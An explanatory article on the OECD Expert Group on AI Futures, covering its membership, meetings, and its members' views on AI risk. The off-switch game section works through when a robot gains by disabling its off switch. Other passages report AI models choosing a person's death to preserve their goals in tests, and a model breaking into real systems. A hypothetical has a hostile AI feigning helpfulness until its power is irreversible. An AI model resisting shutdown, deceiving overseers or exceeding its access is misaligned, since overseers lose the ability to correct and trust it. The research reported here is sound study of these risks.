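# Members and co-chairs of the OECD Expert Group on AI Futures

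## What the group is and who sat on it

The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures is a panel of outside experts and government officials that advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on the long-term benefits and risks of artificial intelligence. It first met on 13 July 2023, with 54 experts by the official count, and had more than 65 a year later. Its co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German federal official. Members have included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Toby Ord, and staff of Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and DeepMind.

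The OECD is a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich countries. It produces policy analysis and non-binding standards, including its AI Principles of May 2019.

### An adviser without official standing

Ambassadors from the member countries sit on the OECD Council, which takes the organisation's decisions. Committees sit below the Council, and the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), where government delegates discuss AI, sits below the committee for digital policy. A permanent staff, the Secretariat, does the daily work and writes most of the papers. The expert group is outside this hierarchy. It belongs to a network of volunteers that has advised AIGO and the OECD's AI staff "in an informal capacity" since 2020, according to the OECD's concept note for the group. The network's terms of reference of July 2024 state that expert groups "are not official bodies of the OECD" and issue no guidance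 on its behalf.

The Secretariat's AI staff run the group together with the Strategic Foresight Unit, which sits in the Secretary-General's office and studies several possible futures in a structured way, often through scenarios, to test today's policies. In the concept note, the OECD asked the group for insights on milestones in advanced AI, medium and long-term benefits and risks, policies to shape the outcome, the paths that present-day systems such as generative AI might take, and good practice in AI safety. It also included artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the mandate before the members had met to discuss it. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks. The OECD wrote that views differ on how likely AGI is, but that experts broadly agree governments should plan for it.

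The OECD planned 90-minute meetings every six to eight weeks, but the group held seven official meetings in its first twenty months, about half that pace. Staff and co-chairs propose the topics. Members also review drafts and fill in questionnaires between meetings, all of it unpaid. Most meetings fall under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what someone said but not who said it. The published lists of names are therefore unusually important for working out whose opinions the OECD was hearing.

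### The co-chairs

Russell is a professor at Berkeley and directs the Centre for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence there. Rossi is an IBM Fellow and the company's AI Ethics Global Leader. Schönstein was Head of Strategic Foresight and Analysis at the German Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs when the group started. By the group's second meeting, in September 2023, the OECD listed him as Head of General Digital Policy at the Federal Chancellery, the German head of government's office, and he had kept his seat in the group.

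Under the terms of reference, the Secretariat selects co-chairs in consultation with member countries, aiming for a balance between government, private sector and civil society. The co-chairs, a professor, a company ethicist and a civil servant, come close to that balance. Schönstein's first post was at the German labour ministry, which supported an OECD programme on AI and work that included AI foresight. The concept note lists a report for that programme among the group's expected outputs. No published source links the appointment to the ministry's funding, but the ministry was already a partner in the work when one of its officials became co-chair.

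### From a closed workshop to a standing panel

The group had a smaller and narrower forerunner, a closed workshop on future risks from AI that the Secretariat held on 20 October 2022. The workshop was part of a project called Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. According to the OECD summary, the workshop was meant to let staff put key questions to "leading AI technologists" and to inform the organisation's work on AI policy and emerging critical risks.

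Eleven outsiders came, along with nine OECD staff. Four of the eleven worked at AI companies: Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic; Jade Leung of OpenAI; and Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Conrad Tucker was a professor of mechanical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University. The other six came from the small world of institutes and funders that study advanced AI or long-term risk:

- Anthony Aguirre, Future of Life Institute
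- Ben Garfinkel, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford
- Hamish Hobbs, Longview Philanthropy
- Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge
- Helen Toner, Center for Security and Emerging Technology
- Jess Whittlestone, Centre for Long-Term Resilience

All eleven had American or British employers, and none worked for a rights or consumer organisation. The OECD acknowledged this imbalance in a note under the list, describing the event as an initial scoping discussion with experts "focused on the long-term risks" and promising broader input later.

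Seven of the eleven (Aguirre, Hobbs, Leung, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Toner, Tucker and Whittlestone) appear again on the expert group's list of July 2023. Clark, Barnhart, Shah and Garfinkel do not. DeepMind had a different employee on the new list, its policy chief Nicklas Lundblad, while Anthropic had nobody. A high proportion of the eleven returned, but they account for only seven of the list's 54 names. The overlap also doesn't prove that the OECD recruited them through the workshop, because few people worked on these questions in 2022 and any organiser looking for them would have found much the same ones.

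The workshop was one part of the preparation. The OECD's *AI Futures* page lists a roundtable with MIT in January 2022 on AI ten years ahead, and three events on foresight or generative AI between March and May 2023. In the announcement they published on the OECD website the day before the first meeting, the co-chairs said they had spent several months working with both OECD teams to recruit members. They had looked for diversity in gender, geography, subject and "technical versus policy experience", as is common for advisory panels, and also in "positions on current debates in the AI community". The announcement describes those debates as ranging from a golden age for humanity to a risk of extinction. The organisers therefore deliberately sought members who disagreed, but they did not explain how they judged a candidate's position.

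Under the 2024 terms of reference, each member country may also formally nominate up to two members per expert group, as may each of the four standing committees that represent business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community at the OECD. Staff pass the names to the co-chairs, who decide whether to invite them. Co-chairs and staff can also invite people directly, for specialised expertise or to correct an imbalance. If an expert group has two parent bodies within the OECD, both may propose members.

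Members serve one-year terms, and renewal depends partly on attendance. Because a seat is usually tied to a job, members who change employer have to tell the Secretariat and whoever nominated them, who then decide whether the member stays or is replaced.

These rules came a year after the group was formed, so they are weak evidence of how its first members were chosen. An earlier OECD roster, *Liste des participants au groupe d'experts de l'OCDE sur l'IA (ONE AI)*, gives beside each name the committee the person came from or the words "Invited expert". The 2023 list gives only names and employers, so readers cannot tell from it which members a government put forward and which ones Russell, Rossi, Schönstein or the staff picked themselves.

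### The list of July 2023

In its summary of the first meeting, the OECD said the group had 54 experts from at least 21 countries. About a third were women, a share the OECD said it would try to raise. The list of participants in the same document also has 54 names, but the two may not match. Four of the names belong to OECD staff, and the summary mentions members who could not attend and sent written comments, which suggests that not all 54 were present. The OECD probably printed its full roster, including staff, and counted everyone on it. If so, the group began with 50 people from outside the organisation.

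Sorted by the employer given on the list, the names divide like this:

| Employer | Names | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks, foundations, civil society and professional bodies | 18 | Helen Toner (Center for Security and Emerging Technology), Sarah Myers West (AI Now Institute), Holden Karnofsky (Open Philanthropy) |
| Universities and research institutes | 16 | Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Yoshua Bengio (Mila, Quebec), Virginia Dignum (Umeå) |
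| Companies | 9 | Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Jade Leung (OpenAI), Laurens van der Maaten (Meta) |
| Governments and the European Commission | 6 | Michael Schönstein (German labour ministry), Takayuki Honda (Japanese communications ministry), Juha Heikkilä (European Commission) |
| OECD staff | 4 | Karine Perset (AI unit), Rafał Kierzenkowski (strategic foresight) |
| Independent | 1 | Duncan Cass-Beggs |

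Some of these placements are judgement calls. Toner's centre, for instance, is part of Georgetown University but works as a think tank.

Seven of the nine company people came from large technology firms: Microsoft, Meta, DeepMind, OpenAI, IBM, Sony and Intel. The other two ran small businesses, one a newsletter and the other a market research firm. The top row is the most mixed, with two organizations that focus on catastrophic risk (the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience), the digital rights group Access Now, the World Privacy Forum, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry. Judging by affiliation alone, the co-chairs got the range of positions they wanted.

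Five people on the list were specialists in foresight, and four of them had ties to the OECD's own foresight unit. Kierzenkowski was the OECD's Senior Counsellor for Strategic Foresight, and Dexter Docherty was one of its analysts. Cass-Beggs had headed the unit at the time of the 2022 workshop. Hobbs was advising it while working for Longview, which helps donors decide where to give. The fifth was Schönstein. A panel on AI futures needs such people, but their presence also meant that the group included supporters of scenarios as a method from the start.

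Judging by listed employers, the group had no members from Africa, Latin America or China, and none from a trade union. China and the African states are not in the OECD, which would explain their absence. Latin America's absence is harder to explain this way because Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica are all OECD members. More than half of the people listed had American or British employers. The list included two British government officials but none from the US federal government.

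Employers are only a rough guide to where members come from, since a Kenyan researcher at MIT would count as American. The listed employers are in only about a dozen countries, so the official figure of 21 presumably counts nationalities. Some people at the first meeting saw the problem too, and warned against a split in which the OECD sets standards and developing countries follow them.

The most surprising gap is the lack of a union. The concept note lists job displacement among the risks, and one co-chair came from a labour ministry. Unions have their own committee at the OECD with the right to nominate members, and the earlier roster included Anna Byhovskaya of that committee and Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union. The published record does not explain the absence. The committee may have nominated nobody in 2023, or the organisers may have recruited mainly among people who already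 wrote about AI's long-term future, few of whom came from unions.

### Growth, moves and the position in 2026

Not every member attended every meeting. The OECD split the second meeting into two sessions to suit different time zones, and its list of participants has 37 names. Of the seven large technology firms, only IBM and Intel are on that list. Four of the names were new: Nozha Boujemaa of the sports retailer Decathlon, Juraj Čorba of the Slovak digital ministry, Emmanuel Kahembwe of the engineering association VDE UK, and Graham Taylor of Canada's Vector Institute.

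By the fifth meeting, on 25 June 2024, the group had grown to "more than 65" experts (OECD, 2024). Schönstein was absent, and Sebastian Hallensleben, a member who co-chaired another OECD expert group, took his place. Several members complained that the group had become too large for everyone to contribute properly and asked for sub-groups. The complaint was reasonable, since a 90-minute meeting gives 65 people less than a minute and a half each. A trade news article, PPC Land's *OECD Expert Group maps future AI landscape*, says seventy specialists were behind the group's main report in November 2024. That would fit the group's growth, but the OECD's web page for the report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), gives no membership figure for comparison.

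Several members changed jobs but stayed in the group. Besides Schönstein, Amir Banifatemi moved from the prize foundation XPRIZE to AI Commons between the first two meetings. Over the same summer, Cass-Beggs joined the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, to run its Global AI Risk Initiative. Hobbs's move matters most for the group's output. He attended the 2022 workshop as an employee of Longview, but by September 2023 he was listed only in his advisory role at the Strategic Foresight Unit. He later drafted a major OECD paper on AI scenarios as a member of that unit.

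In 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative. The expert group's sixth meeting, on 14 November 2024, directly followed a GPAI plenary, and the OECD (2025) noted that GPAI delegates were welcome to take part. The seventh meeting, the latest on record, took place online on 17 March 2025, and the OECD (2025) summary lists the same three co-chairs. At that meeting they launched the sub-groups that members had asked for, one on how far AI capabilities might advance and one on agentic AI, meaning systems that act with some autonomy. An Anthropic employee gave a demonstration, though the summary does not identify her as a member.

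It is unclear whether the group still meets. In January 2026, the OECD's list of meeting summaries ended with the seventh meeting. The following month, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) thanked the group's members for "their insightful comments" in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, and separately thanked Russell and Bengio as external experts. The paper's analysis stops at October 2025, so the members probably commented during 2025.

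Other bodies now work on some of the same topics. A separate Expert Group on Agentic AI developed a report on that subject, according to the OECD's *What agentic AI is and does*, and the group may have grown out of the 2025 sub-group. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes an expert community organised into working groups that follow GPAI's programme. The public record contains no announcement that the futures group has closed and no change of co-chairs. The futures group's web page was still online in November 2026, but the last meeting it lists is the third, in November 2023.

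## The three co-chairs and their views on AI risk

Russell has argued for years that advanced AI could lead to human extinction, and he has given governments fairly detailed advice on what to do about it. Rossi's and Schönstein's views are harder to determine. The OECD's meeting summaries name the co-chairs when they present or chair, but attribute opinions from the discussion to "one expert" or similar, in keeping with the Chatham House Rule. The remarks attributed to Rossi and Schönstein by name are therefore mostly about the group's agenda.

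All three put their names to one text, the July 2023 announcement on the OECD website. They wrote that present-day problems are "critical and real", and that responsible policymaking also means preparing for later ones. Their table of possible future risks lists "inability to control superhuman intelligence" alongside extreme concentrations of power, cyber weapons and worsening inequality. They reported that many experts worry about keeping increasingly general systems safe, but did not say how likely they thought the worst outcomes were. The text commits each of them to little more than treating loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system, as a proper subject for governments.

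### Russell's argument about objectives

Russell co-wrote a widely used AI textbook with Peter Norvig, and the Royal Society elected him a fellow in 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *Stuart Russell* profile page. He told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the textbook's first edition, in 1994, already had a chapter called "What if we succeed?" At the time he thought dangerous systems were very far off and researchers would find safeguards along the way. During a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014, he began to see a possible path to AGI and started working on how people could stay in control.

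Russell starts from what he calls the standard model, the way the field has usually built intelligent machines. People give a machine an objective, and the machine finds actions that achieve it. This works for chess, where the objective is easy to write down, but fails when the objective leaves out something people care about. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, a submission to a US Senate forum, Russell (2023) called this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His early example was social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks learned to manipulate users and polarise societies. A more capable machine with a wrong objective could also block human interference, acquire resources and deceive people, since these help it reach the objective.

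By the same logic, an AI system would resist shutdown even without a survival instinct because, as Russell has put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

Russell and three co-authors turned this into a small mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the model, a robot is considering an action but does not know its value to a human. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, who in the simplest version always chooses correctly.

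Suppose the robot's estimate is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The options then compare like this:

| Robot's choice | If the action helps (60%) | If the action harms (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Waiting is best because the human stops the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. If she presses the switch, that is evidence that the action was bad, so a robot with this aim has no reason to stop her. This holds only if her choice depends on what is good for her. If the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options.

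If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10 and the human never errs, acting and waiting both yield 10, so the robot gains nothing from leaving the switch alone. If the human wrongly presses it one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, and the robot does better by disabling the switch. The robot makes the same calculation when its certainty is mistaken, which is the case Russell worries about.

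Human error also weakens the uncertain robot's incentive to defer. If the human chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting in the 60/40 example is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 40%. For a robot that is 95% confident, the limit drops to 5%. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that leans towards acting will defer only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is harmful. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But it also means that a machine has less reason to accept correction as it becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

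Later work has generalised the result without removing this limit. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original's assumptions about beliefs and human error were typically unrealistic, and extends the analysis to any set of beliefs and any pattern of error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modelled humans with limited reasoning ability and again found that a machine must be uncertain about what the human wants if it is to leave its off switch enabled, though the toddler case shows that this uncertainty isn't sufficient.

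A bigger difficulty is that the robot in the game is designed with the goal of serving the human, and companies do not build today's chatbots that way. Russell himself told the Senate forum that developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to imitate people. He said the models may absorb human-like goals in the process, and that nobody can determine what those goals are. The off-switch game is therefore an argument for a different kind of AI system, not a method for repairing the existing kind.

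Russell has kept to this position. In October 2026 he commented on OpenAI's decision not to release a model it had planned to call GPT-6.1 Astra, after concerns about its alignment, meaning how far an AI system pursues the goals and values its designers or users intend. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reported that he regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014. He said people take it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable. A month later, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he proposed that AI systems should stay uncertain about their goals and, when they lack information, put humanity's interests ahead of the individual user's. That goes beyond the 2016 model, which includes only one human and so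 doesn't cover conflicts between what different people want.

### What Russell asks of governments

Russell's main demand is that developers prove to a regulator that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants have to. He concedes that "safe" is too vague to test. In December 2023, he proposed to the Senate forum that governments at least require proof that a system will not cross certain "red lines", such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. Any system that crossed one would have to come off the market immediately, and its provider might be fined. Copies of open-source models would have to register themselves and contain code that lets a regulator shut them down. He also wanted an international coordinating body and a joint research effort on safety.

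When he spoke to Handelsblatt in January 2026, his examples had changed a little. He still included self-replication, and added AI systems that pass themselves off as human or advise terrorists on biological weapons. He also said that rules in general are effective only if following them necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level, which for human extinction is presumably zero. If the inner workings of language models are as opaque as Russell says, their developers probably could not meet this standard today, and a law based on it would act as a moratorium on the most powerful models. Russell partly accepts this consequence. He expects red lines to push companies into research on predictable systems, and he argues that many of AI's benefits, such as protein structure prediction, come from specialised programs and do not need AGI.

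In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter, written by Russell and others, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. Russell told Handelsblatt that the letter was not meant as a demand for a ban, only as a condition that has to come first. That reading is somewhat mild, since the letter uses the word "prohibition", but the prohibition would end once the conditions were met. In his Senate submission, he had quoted an earlier statement, the one-sentence declaration of May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

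Russell is alarmed about AI even though he does not think AGI is likely soon. In the same interview, he put the chance that the necessary breakthroughs arrive before the AI investment bubble bursts at about 25%, which he described as a gut feeling, and the chance of a crash at 75%. He also mentioned extinction probabilities from 5% to 50%, but he attributed these to people in the industry and gave no figure of his own.

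Russell's language became sharper during 2026. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported his warning in February that the race between companies could risk human extinction. He criticized governments as much as companies, because he believes governments allow private firms to "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Gairola, 2026, *Stuart Russell Says AI Could Turn Humans 'Into Less Than A Human'*). He told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that nearly all the leading AI chief executives admit the risk is enormous and say in private that they wish they could stop. One of them, he said, regarded a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the best case, because it would make governments regulate. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, he said they carry on because investors would fire a chief executive who stopped alone,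 so each will stop only if all the others do.

These conversations are hearsay, and most of the executives are unnamed, but the argument about competition doesn't depend on the conversations. If stopping alone ruins a company, only an agreement among all the companies or a rule from outside can slow the race, whatever the executives feel about it.

In a November 2026 interview reported by Daily Baltic, Russell said that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, could within a year pose a threat comparable to handing weapons to billions of people. He said users can strip out the safeguards and use the models to create biological weapons. Nobody can recall software once it has spread, so he suggested building a security lock into the chips. He had already told the Senate in 2023 about a hardware-based proposal to stop unsafe systems from running.

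As co-chair of the OECD group, he has been much more restrained. In June 2024, according to the OECD, he asked members for unexplored ideas and reminded them that their mandate was to look beyond immediate issues. In March 2025 he asked whether a proposed set of scenarios had the right levels and what would make them rigorous, then announced a survey to gather more answers. He did not promote red lines or proof before release in any of these recorded remarks. He may have argued for both in the discussions, but the summaries don't name the speakers.

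### Rossi on agents and the group's agenda

Rossi is a researcher as well as IBM's head of AI ethics. Emerj, group member Daniel Faggella's market research firm, lists her as a Distinguished Research Staff Member at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center.

Her fullest statement of risk in the group's records is a talk on agentic AI in March 2025. According to the OECD summary, she described agentic systems as able to act on explicit or implicit objectives. They combine language models with tools, planning software and datasets, and these parts interact "sometimes without full user control". She distinguished three things such systems can do: take actions that change the world, such as booking a flight or transferring money; consult a resource or use a tool; and choose which process or resource to rely on. Even that choice could introduce bias or have unintended consequences.

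She then listed the risks that agents make worse: unfairness, bias, overreliance on the system, and problems of value alignment. She was also concerned about evaluation, because testers cannot assess risk across the whole system, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and its compliance with regulations is difficult to establish. All of these concerns could apply to a product already on sale. The summary contains no remark by her on extinction or on when AGI might arrive, but she had been asked to introduce a project on agents, so the omission is weak evidence of her views on either.

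In June 2024 Rossi presented the plan for the group's second year, with the motto "narrow, deep, and unique". The aim was to work only where the group and the OECD had something to add. Proposed topics included autonomous agents, AI's effect on surveillance, and risk thresholds (levels of risk or computing power above which extra rules apply). Another proposed topic was where members disagreed, for example on loss of control, so that policymakers could understand the different sides. Because the plan came from all the co-chairs and the Secretariat, it is weaker evidence of Rossi's own priorities than the talk on agents.

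Her views should also be kept separate from IBM's, because the OECD summaries present her remarks as those of a co-chair, not as company policy. The OECD's *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* (2023) summarises an event that the three co-chairs led in May 2023 with 14 other experts. Participants stressed the need to regulate applications of generative AI "rather than the technology itself". Under that approach, a hospital's use of a chatbot would face strict rules, but the underlying model would not. The OECD recorded the discussion without names, so it is not clear whether this view was hers. The same summary includes an anonymous written submission in favour of compulsory testing of models for dangerous capabilities, which is much closer to Russell's position.

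### Schönstein's record

Schönstein's remarks in the summaries are almost entirely about process. In November 2024 he told members that they had identified and ranked more than 100 potential benefits, risks and policies in their first year, and that the OECD had used their scenarios in a high-level meeting on the future of AI governance. He also announced that the group would move to detailed studies of single topics. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) links his first post to the Policy Lab Digital, Work & Society, so he came to the group from work on technology and employment.

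His most substantial recorded contribution came in March 2025, when he presented the plan for four scenarios of future AI capabilities: a plateau, incremental advance, substantial advance and transformative advance. Each would describe how well AI performs particular tasks, how wide a range of tasks it can handle, and whether it keeps learning after its release. The group would then collect evidence for and against each scenario, judge their relative likelihood and work out what each would mean for policy. Members objected that 2035 was too distant a target date and that the scenarios differed only in how far capability rose, leaving out politics and economics. Hobbs and colleagues kept the four scenarios in the version published in 2026.

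The only statement Schönstein makes in these records about how dangerous AI is is the announcement he shared with Russell and Rossi. The plan he presented covers outcomes from stagnation to transformation, so it doesn't show which one he expects. His posts in the German government are no basis for guessing his other views on the risk. He asked governments to have policies ready for several different rates of progress.

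### Where Russell and Rossi agree and differ

Russell and Rossi both put their names to a list of risks that includes losing control of superhuman AI, and both treat value alignment as an unsolved problem. They also see much of the danger in systems that act on objectives their users have not fully specified or cannot fully oversee. Russell's Senate submission also covers the nearer-term problems of biased decisions, disinformation and lost jobs, so he would be familiar with Rossi's worries about fairness.

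Russell starts from the prospect of machines more powerful than people and concludes that governments must stop companies from releasing systems they cannot prove safe. Rossi's talk started from agents that book flights and move money, and ended with questions about how to define them. The comparison is uneven, because he was addressing legislators and newspapers while she was opening a discussion among experts. Still, her point about evaluation bears directly on his demand, because if testers cannot assess an agent's risks as a whole or reliably reproduce its behaviour, its developer cannot supply the proof Russell wants. Russell would see that as a reason to keep the agent off the market. In the remarks on record, Rossi called evaluation a challenge and did not say whether release should wait.

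## What prominent members have said about AI risk

The Chatham House Rule hides ordinary members' opinions even more than the co-chairs', so readers have to rely on what members have published or said in public. A member's employer is a poor guide to their views. In July 2023 the OECD listed Holden Karnofsky under Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Two years later he was working at Anthropic and explaining why he thought it was the right place to be.

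Public debate about AI risk has four broad positions. Some people think advanced AI could cause extinction or another catastrophe and that governments must act now. Others want to deal first with the harm AI already does and with the power of the companies that sell it. Others think governments first need the staff, testing skills and legal powers to enforce any rules. Some want AI's benefits to count for at least as much as its dangers.

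The 2023 list includes Sarah Myers West, then managing director of the AI Now Institute; Markus Anderljung, then head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI; and Hiroaki Kitano, then chief technology officer at Sony. Members' jobs don't establish their views on AI risk, and a technology executive may well be frightened of AI. Yoshua Bengio and Holden Karnofsky have both explained their views at length. They agree that AI could be catastrophic but disagree about how people who are worried about it should respond.

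### Bengio's case for acting now

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. In an open letter, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), he wrote that he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. ChatGPT changed his mind by making him realise that the field was much closer than he had assumed to very capable systems that nobody knew how to control.

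His argument is close to Russell's point about machines that resist being switched off. He told the Wall Street Journal, as Fortune reported, that machines much smarter than people and with "their own preservation goals" would be like a competitor to humanity. He also cited experiments in which an AI system could preserve its goals only by causing a person's death, and sometimes chose to do so. Researchers build such dilemmas on purpose, so the results are evidence of what a model may do when forced to choose, but little evidence of how often it would face such a choice.

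In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026, Bengio named three global threats: catastrophic misuse (for example by terrorists), concentration of power, and loss of control. He asked for the most advanced AI to be licensed, as medicines and aircraft are, and for compulsory liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy. This is stricter than Russell's demand for proof before release, and it would cover accidents while a company is still testing a model.

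Insurance would give somebody other than the developer a financial reason to inspect a system, since an insurer could charge careless companies more. It would work best for moderate-sized accidents. No insurer could pay for the worst outcomes Bengio fears, so his proposal depends on the licence for those.

In the October letter, Bengio wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Read literally, that would rule out any powerful system whose developers could not reduce the risk to zero, which nobody can do at present. Bengio thinks the solution is a different kind of AI. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that will not scheme against its users. In October 2026 he reported that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to it.

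### Should worried people work at AI companies?

Bengio addressed the letter to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He granted that there are real reasons to stay at a leading AI company, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, on colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down. Bengio concluded that people who truly put safety first should leave.

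Karnofsky had defended the opposite choice fourteen months earlier, in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025. But he also rated humanity's handling of AI close to zero out of ten, and said that if people stay this reckless, the odds of things going well are roughly even. He compared advanced AI to a second species able to transform the world. He suggested that a hostile system's best strategy might be to be helpful and honest while people hand it more and more responsibility, until it is too late to take any of it back.

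Karnofsky defends working at Anthropic partly because he thinks too many of its competitors don't believe in the risk from AI or don't care about it. He therefore disagrees with the many people who see the AI race as a coordination problem, in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to go first. If Anthropic dropped out, he said, these competitors would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and of recruiting ambitious staff. He also considered what would happen if everyone who shares his concerns stayed away from AI companies. He expected progress to slow slightly, which he would welcome, but thought the overall effect would be bad.

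This contradicts what Russell has said about chief executives who privately wish they could stop. If Russell is right, the companies might keep to an agreement because they would welcome it, but if Karnofsky is right, someone would have to impose one. Public evidence since 2025 has shifted towards Russell's view. Bengio noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches to the Security Council that were very similar to his own, and Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of development. Such statements are easy to make, however, and Bengio complained that the chief executives' actions did not match their words.

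Karnofsky's hypothetical also doesn't quite answer Bengio, who wants people to keep working on safety elsewhere. If they left, the only work lost would be what can't be done from outside, though Karnofsky thinks there is a lot of it. In his view, a frontier company can develop precautions so cheap that its rivals have no reason to refuse them. He took the idea from Open Philanthropy's farm animal campaigns, in which a handful of protesters could get a food company to promise cage-free eggs because the change cost it little. He estimates that companies kept about half of those promises, perhaps more.

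This approach works only for precautions that place little burden on a company. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing dangerous capabilities. Under the old version, reaching certain capability levels could have triggered very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down to put safeguards in place and others did not, and that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. Both arguments are reasonable, but they also mean that a voluntary promise is least reliable when it is burdensome to keep. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, accepts much of this, since he told Wiblin that AI cannot become low-risk without government policy.

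He is also married to Anthropic's president and co-founder, and said that he was not a neutral party. The conflict of interest has grown since. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic went public in November 2026 and that its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day before slipping towards $1 trillion. His argument could still be right, but his assurance that safety is the company's top priority needs support from people who don't gain from it.

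Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading AI company to invest too little in safety, and that he was joining METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff who remain at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

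METR's role is also a partial test of how much people can do from outside. After Claude, Anthropic's AI model, broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic gave METR wide access to its records and let staff share confidential information. Outsiders could therefore investigate in depth, but only because Anthropic agreed, and at first for only eight weeks. While access depends on a company's consent, the case for leaving is stronger for people who can get such access elsewhere than for those whose work depends on a company's own models. Laws that guaranteed outside investigators access would weaken Karnofsky's argument considerably.

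Jade Leung, another member, was governance lead at OpenAI when the group began. That alone doesn't reveal which side she would take.

### Could AI escape human control soon?

According to the OECD, when Bengio presented the draft international safety report to the group in November 2024, he and a colleague said experts disagreed about risk mainly because they had different expectations of how fast AI would improve. Todd (2026) compared such expectations with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were the furthest off. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

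Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

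Progress has still been slower than in the most dramatic scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), which describes AI taking over its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure later revised to about 75%. Todd's estimate is 70% to 90%. At the 65% pace, AI would jump to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, but this doesn't account for the slower growth in computing power and staff that Lifland and Kokotajlo expect. Todd also noted that forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

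Anyone who dismissed loss of control because powerful AI was decades away has therefore lost their best argument. But Todd's numbers measure ability, and a very capable system might still follow instructions. The numbers also strengthen the case for giving AI's benefits more weight, because if AI can solve hundreds of open mathematical problems in a year, slowing it down would delay real benefits. Karnofsky is sympathetic to this argument, since he would let people develop almost every other technology without such caution.

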